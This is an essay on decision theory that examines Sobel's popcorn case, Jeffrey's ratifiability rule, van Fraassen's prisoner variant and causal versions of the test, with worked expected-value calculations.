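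The two cases also differ for a causal deliberator. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, describes how the man in Damascus undermines each of his leanings. As he leans towards Aleppo, he comes to think Death is probably there, and Damascus looks better. If his beliefs change continuously, he settles where the two cities look equally good. The moviegoer's leanings reinforce themselves, so with *p* and *q* fixed, her probability of going rises if it starts above 0.47 and falls if it starts below.

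### Which meeting point is reasonable?

Meeting halfway is hard to justify in the popcorn case. It gives *p* and *q* equal weight, although the agent starts out 49 times as likely to stay as to go, so it would raise her overall probability of popcorn from 0.029 to 0.48 without any new evidence from the lobby. It would have the same effect on a causal deliberator who was almost certain to stay, and she too would eventually go for popcorn.

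A better rule would move *p* and *q* towards her current overall probability of popcorn, which weights them by how likely each act is. Her overall probability then changes only when her act probability does, and the outcome depends on whether the correlation fades faster than her confidence in going rises. If the correlation fades before her confidence has risen much, the probability of popcorn remains near 0.029, and the evidential deliberator becomes less inclined to go and ends up staying. If her confidence rises first, she is nearly sure of popcorn by the time the correlation fades, and she goes. A causal deliberator stays whichever process is faster, because her probability of going never rises. Khan likewise finds that the relative strength of the two processes matters in Death in Damascus.

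How quickly the correlation should disappear depends on whether the moviegoer's calculations give her evidence about the lobby. In a passage that Harper quotes, Skyrms calls modelling learning in deliberation delicate because "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information". If her calculations give her no evidence about the lobby, the correlation should be gone before her leanings can affect her opinion of it. If they do give her evidence, as they would if the manager had foreseen them, her opinion should change with her leanings. Huttegger's model is compatible with either answer, and he could leave the question open because both answers lead to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

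### Does the moviegoer act with integrity?

Huttegger expects deliberation to remove the correlation for an agent who acts with "integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and the decision rule she regards as correct. He does not claim that it always does so. Someone who thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions may not meet this condition. However long she deliberates, she could still learn something new about the boxes from her act, and she might end up taking only one.

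The moviegoer in the signal version seems to fail it too. She is nearly sure that she will go if and only if a message she cannot consciously see moves her to. Sobel even imagines the signal undoing a final decision to stay, so that she goes intentionally but not because of any decision. If the signal instead worked by strengthening her desire for popcorn, she could notice the stronger desire, and it would be the tickle Sobel designed the case to exclude.

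The signal version is therefore one of the cases in which Huttegger expects the theories to disagree, so it is not a counterexample to his restricted claim. He adds that a causal theorist in this case also has a problem, since she believes that something besides her reasons is influencing her, and she may "choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

The manager version is harder for Huttegger. A customer can believe that her choice depends entirely on her beliefs, desires and decision rule, and that the manager predicts it from these. She then acts with integrity, and deliberation should make her act independent of the popcorn. But if her confidence that she will go rises before the correlation fades, she will go, while a causal deliberator with the same initial beliefs and equal integrity will stay. Huttegger argued for his reconciliation within Newcomb's problem, where this independence is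 enough to make both deliberators take both boxes. It is not enough in the manager's theatre, because neither act is dominant there.

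## Whether requiring a ratifiable choice solves the problem

Eells kept the evidential rule and relied on the agent's self-knowledge to make it give the right answers, but Jeffrey changed the rule. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he proposed that an agent should make "ratifiable" decisions, meaning decisions that still look best when she supposes she has made them. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's romantic version of the rule, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

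Sobel makes this precise. Let *A*\* be a final decision to do *A*. The agent supposes that she is certain of *A*\* and works out the desirability of every act *B* on that supposition:

$$V(B \mid A^*) = \sum_i D(S_i \& B)\, P(S_i \mid B \& A^*)$$

*A* is ratifiable if $V(A \mid A^*)$ is at least as great as $V(B \mid A^*)$ for every alternative *B*.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has finally decided to take one box. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the million is then 90% probable whether or not she carries out her decision, because he predicted the decision. Taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If we suppose instead that she has decided to take both, taking both is worth $101,000 and taking one is worth $100,000, so taking both is the only ratifiable act. Once the decision is supposed, the act gives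 no further evidence about the prediction, just as it would give none if she knew of a tickle. But she can suppose a decision without knowing her own beliefs and desires. Sobel suspects that this was part of the rule's appeal, since it could then guide less sophisticated agents.

The comparison makes sense only if a decision is distinct from the act that follows it. If deciding to take one box were the same as taking it, "she has decided on one box and takes both" would have a probability of zero, and the formula would leave the value of taking both undefined. Rabinowicz (1985) explains in *Om ratifikationismen* that for Jeffrey a decision is final when the agent will not change it, but there must always be some probability, however small, that she will fail to carry it out. A change of mind does not count as such a failure. Jeffrey's examples are a cerebral haemorrhage that prevents someone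 from confessing to a crime, and a secret dose of a truth drug that makes her confess against her decision.

### Two prisoners and a shared mishap

Jeffrey's main illustration was the prisoner's dilemma. The police hold two prisoners apart, and each must confess or stay silent. Sobel's values for one of them are years in prison with a minus sign:

| | The other confesses | The other stays silent |
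|---|---|---|
| I confess | −4 | 0 |
| I stay silent | −10 | −1 |

Confessing is the dominant act. But if the prisoners think alike, each may see his own choice as strong evidence of the other's. Silence then has a desirability of about −1 and confessing about −4, so the original evidential rule recommends silence.

Suppose each prisoner thinks that, given his decision, his actual act gives no further evidence about what the other does. If he assumes that his final decision is to confess, the other is almost certainly confessing too, so confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10. If he assumes that his final decision is to stay silent, the other is almost certainly silent too, so confessing is worth about 0 and silence about −1. Confessing does better in both cases, so it is the only ratifiable act, and Jeffrey thought it was the right one.

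Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which the rule fails. In it, whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision is likely to affect the other in the same way. If a prisoner has made a final decision to confess, learning that he will not confess after all would be evidence that the other will not either. Silence would then be worth about −1 and confessing about −4, so confessing is no longer ratifiable. Silence is ratifiable, because a prisoner who had decided on silence but confessed anyway would expect the other to confess as well.

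According to Sobel, Jeffrey endorsed the rule in 1981 but no longer thought it a general solution when he was finishing the 1983 edition. Jeffrey writes in its preface that the rule gives the right solutions in many "(alas! not all)" of the troublesome cases, and Sobel believes he added the parenthesis at the last moment. In his later chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey acknowledges that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he doubted that Newcomb problems are decision problems at all, because the conditional probabilities they specify already fix how likely the agent is to choose each act. The popcorn table does the same, since its entries imply a 2% probability of going. James Joyce, who wrote the biographical entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, rejects this later view and still counts Newcomb problems against Jeffrey's theory.

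Sobel finds van Fraassen's variant hard to believe because the mishaps must be things like strokes, and it is not plausible that one prisoner would have a stroke if and only if the other did. This seems too quick, since a fire alarm that emptied the police station would stop both from confessing, and a truth drug in a shared pot of tea would make both confess. With Sobel's values, confessing fails the test whenever one prisoner's failure to confess would make it more than two-thirds probable that the other had failed too. Shared accidents would therefore have to outnumber private ones by a good margin, which is unusual but easy to imagine. Sobel himself says plausibility is not the main point, since a possible case is enough to refute a general rule.

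Armendt uses the same variant against Eells, as an example of how an act can remain evidence about the state because of slips, no matter how well the agent knows his own mind.

### Sobel's argument from the popcorn case

Sobel thought the popcorn case was a more decisive objection because it doesn't require an odd coincidence of accidents. He gives no figures, but the illustrative figures used earlier fit his argument.

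Suppose that the moviegoer is certain that she has finally decided to go. She is then nearly sure that there is popcorn, because hardly anything except the signal would have led her to that decision. If she failed to go, the cause would be something like a stroke, which has nothing to do with the stock in the lobby. The probability of popcorn is therefore 0.95 whether she goes or not:

$$V(\text{go} \mid \text{go}^*) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-10) = 9$$

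$$V(\text{stay} \mid \text{go}^*) = 0.95 \times (-2) + 0.05 \times 0 = -1.9$$

Going is ratifiable.

Suppose instead that she is certain of a final decision to stay. If she stays, there is almost certainly no popcorn. If she goes despite her decision, the natural explanation is that the signal got her out of her seat. The probabilities of popcorn given each act are therefore the ones she started with, so going is worth 9 and staying about −0.02, as in the original evidential calculation. Staying is not ratifiable, so under Jeffrey's rule she goes to the lobby although she is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out.

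A defender could point out that, according to Rabinowicz, Jeffrey explicitly limited the rule to cases in which the decision screens off the act, so that carrying out the decision or failing to gives no further evidence about the state. The moviegoer's decision to stay does not screen off her act. The limited rule therefore avoids giving her bad advice only because it does not apply to her choice.

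The limit does not save the rule in other cases either. Rabinowicz describes two travellers who want to meet and who think so much alike that each expects the other to decide as he does. They come from different places, and each reaches a fork. They will meet if both go straight ahead, on an expensive toll road, or if one goes left and the other right. The left-hand road is comfortable, and both have usually taken it. Each therefore thinks the other will probably go left, so causal decision theory recommends going right. But if he supposes that he has decided to go right, he expects the other to go right too, and they would miss each other. The same happens if he supposes that he has decided to go left. The toll road is the only ratifiable choice, so the rule conflicts with causal decision theory even though each traveller's decision screens off his act.

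### Going to the lobby against a final decision

Sobel's argument has a weak point in how the signal works. In the original story, the signal changes the moviegoer's mind. But she will not change a final decision, and Sobel relies on this when he criticizes van Fraassen's variant. If the signal could work only by changing her mind, a final decision to stay would imply that it had not worked. If she went anyway, something else would have to be the cause, such as an usher clearing the hall, so her going would be little evidence of popcorn. Going would be worth about −9.8 and staying −0.02, so staying would be ratifiable.

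So Sobel needs the signal to have a second way of moving her, and he suggests that she might go "intentionally", knowing what she was doing, without having decided to. He holds that decisions come before all deliberate acts but not before all voluntary and intentional ones. This seems right about people. Someone who has firmly resolved not to look at her phone can find that she has picked it up, neither by accident nor because of a new decision. The signal could work like that, though this is an addition to the story. It would also have to be the most likely explanation of her going, since staying fails the test only if her going after deciding to stay would make popcorn at least about as likely as not.

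Sobel can replace the signal with a manager who predicts his customers in the argument against Eells, but he can do so here only if the manager foresees slips as well as decisions. If the manager foresees only decisions, a customer who has decided to stay but somehow ends up in the lobby will find no popcorn at the counter, so staying is ratifiable.

It is also doubtful that she can choose to go against a final decision. Once she has finally decided to stay, she could choose to go only by making another decision, and the supposition that her decision is final rules that out. The figure of 9 for going therefore measures how welcome it would be to learn that the signal had moved her, not the merit of an option still open to her. This complaint is fair, but it counts more against Jeffrey's definition than against Sobel's example, because the definition always compares carrying out a decision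 with failing to carry it out. In Newcomb's problem this comparison happens to give the causal theorist's answer, because failing to carry out a decision is no evidence about what is in the boxes.

### A causal version of the test

What the agent presumably wants to know is how well she would have done by acting differently, with the world as her choice suggests it is. Skyrms defines ratifiability in this way. His definition supposes the act itself, takes the probabilities of the states on that supposition, and uses the same probabilities to evaluate every alternative:

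$$U(B \mid A) = \sum_i D(S_i \& B)\, P(S_i \mid A)$$

An act *A* is ratifiable if $U(A \mid A)$ is at least as great as $U(B \mid A)$ for every act *B*. This version does not require a gap between decision and act, so it does not need examples in which a stroke or a truth drug comes between them. But it needs states that the agent's acts do not influence, and choosing those states requires the kind of causal judgment Jeffrey had hoped to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related argument by Joyce that the motive for requiring ratifiability was causal even in Jeffrey's own version.

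The two versions differ in one figure:

| Supposition | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| She has finally decided to go (Sobel's version) | 9 | −1.9 |
| She has finally decided to stay (Sobel's version) | 9 | −0.02 |
| She goes (causal version) | 9 | −1.9 |
| She stays (causal version) | −9.8 | −0.02 |

If she stays, there is almost certainly no popcorn and a trip to the lobby would have been wasted, so staying passes the causal test. Going also passes, because if she goes, there is probably popcorn and she would have been sorry to miss it.

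Skyrms proves that if an act remains ratifiable up to the moment of choice, and the conditional probabilities change continuously, then an agent who becomes certain of that act is choosing the act with the highest causal expected value given her beliefs at that moment. This result is little help to the moviegoer, because it holds whether she ends up going or staying, and Sobel objected to how she came by her final beliefs.

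Self-knowledge does not narrow the choice in the popcorn case either. Skyrms shows that an agent who knows she will maximize causal expected value, and knows what she would choose on any information she might get first, must already be certain that she will do something ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so she gives taking one box a probability of zero, and the conflict between evidential and causal decision theory cannot arise. Skyrms concludes that the difficult cases for such agents are ones like the Nice Demon, where both acts are ratifiable. The popcorn case is also difficult for them because both of its acts are ratifiable.

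### Choosing between two ratifiable acts

As Joyce's entry describes Jeffrey's rule, the agent first discards every unratifiable act and then maximizes expected value among the rest. If she discards nothing, her choice depends only on expected value. The causal formula, applied to her initial beliefs, still favours staying, and the evidential formula still favours going, so the test does not settle the original dispute.

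She might instead ask which act would leave her better off given that she does it. She would then compare $U(\text{go} \mid \text{go})$ with $U(\text{stay} \mid \text{stay})$, which are again 9 and −0.02. But Skyrms points out that the causal value of an act, supposing she does it, is its evidential value, so she would again be using evidential decision theory.

Another proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to J. Dimitri Gallow and David Barnett, treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. The better an act is than its alternative, supposing the agent does it, the higher it scores. Going scores 9 − (−1.9) = 10.9 and staying scores −0.02 − (−9.8), or about 9.8, so the proposal narrowly favors going. Jack Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an act that the agent will do and that has the best prospects given that she does it. Staying is such an act if the moviegoer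 will stay.

The choice could instead depend on where the moviegoer's deliberation starts, in which case a causal deliberator with her beliefs stays. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* raises the worry that, in Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent may settle on a poor stopping point when several are available and some are better than others. This matters little in the signal version, because wanting a better stopping point does not affect whether there is popcorn in the lobby. In the manager version, a customer may well regret having started out thinking she was unlikely to go.

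### Does causal decision theory need the test?

Some causal theorists have added a ratifiability test to their own theory. Armendt thinks it unnecessary, and discusses an example from Eells and Harper in which a reliable predictor has forecast whether the agent will choose act C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

Only B is ratifiable. If she chooses A, the forecast was probably "not C" and B would have been better. If she chooses C, A would have been better. But causal decision theory recommends B only if she thinks the probability that the forecast was C is less than one-third. It recommends C if she thinks the probability is between one-third and one-half, and A if she thinks it is higher. Eells and Harper consider B correct whatever probability she assigns, and they fault the theory for sometimes recommending A or C.

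Armendt replies that an agent whose beliefs favour A should choose A. Watching herself deliberate may teach her something that changes those beliefs, but he thinks this is no reason to change the theory. He distinguishes a ratifiable choice, which she would remain happy with after making it, from a correct choice, which maximizes causal expected utility. The same act is usually both. Halpern (2018), in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, agrees that an agent should follow causal decision theory even when she can expect some regret.

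Armendt's position fits the signal version of the popcorn case. The moviegoer should stay because she is nearly sure that there is no popcorn, and she has no reason to leave her seat just because she would also have been content to go.
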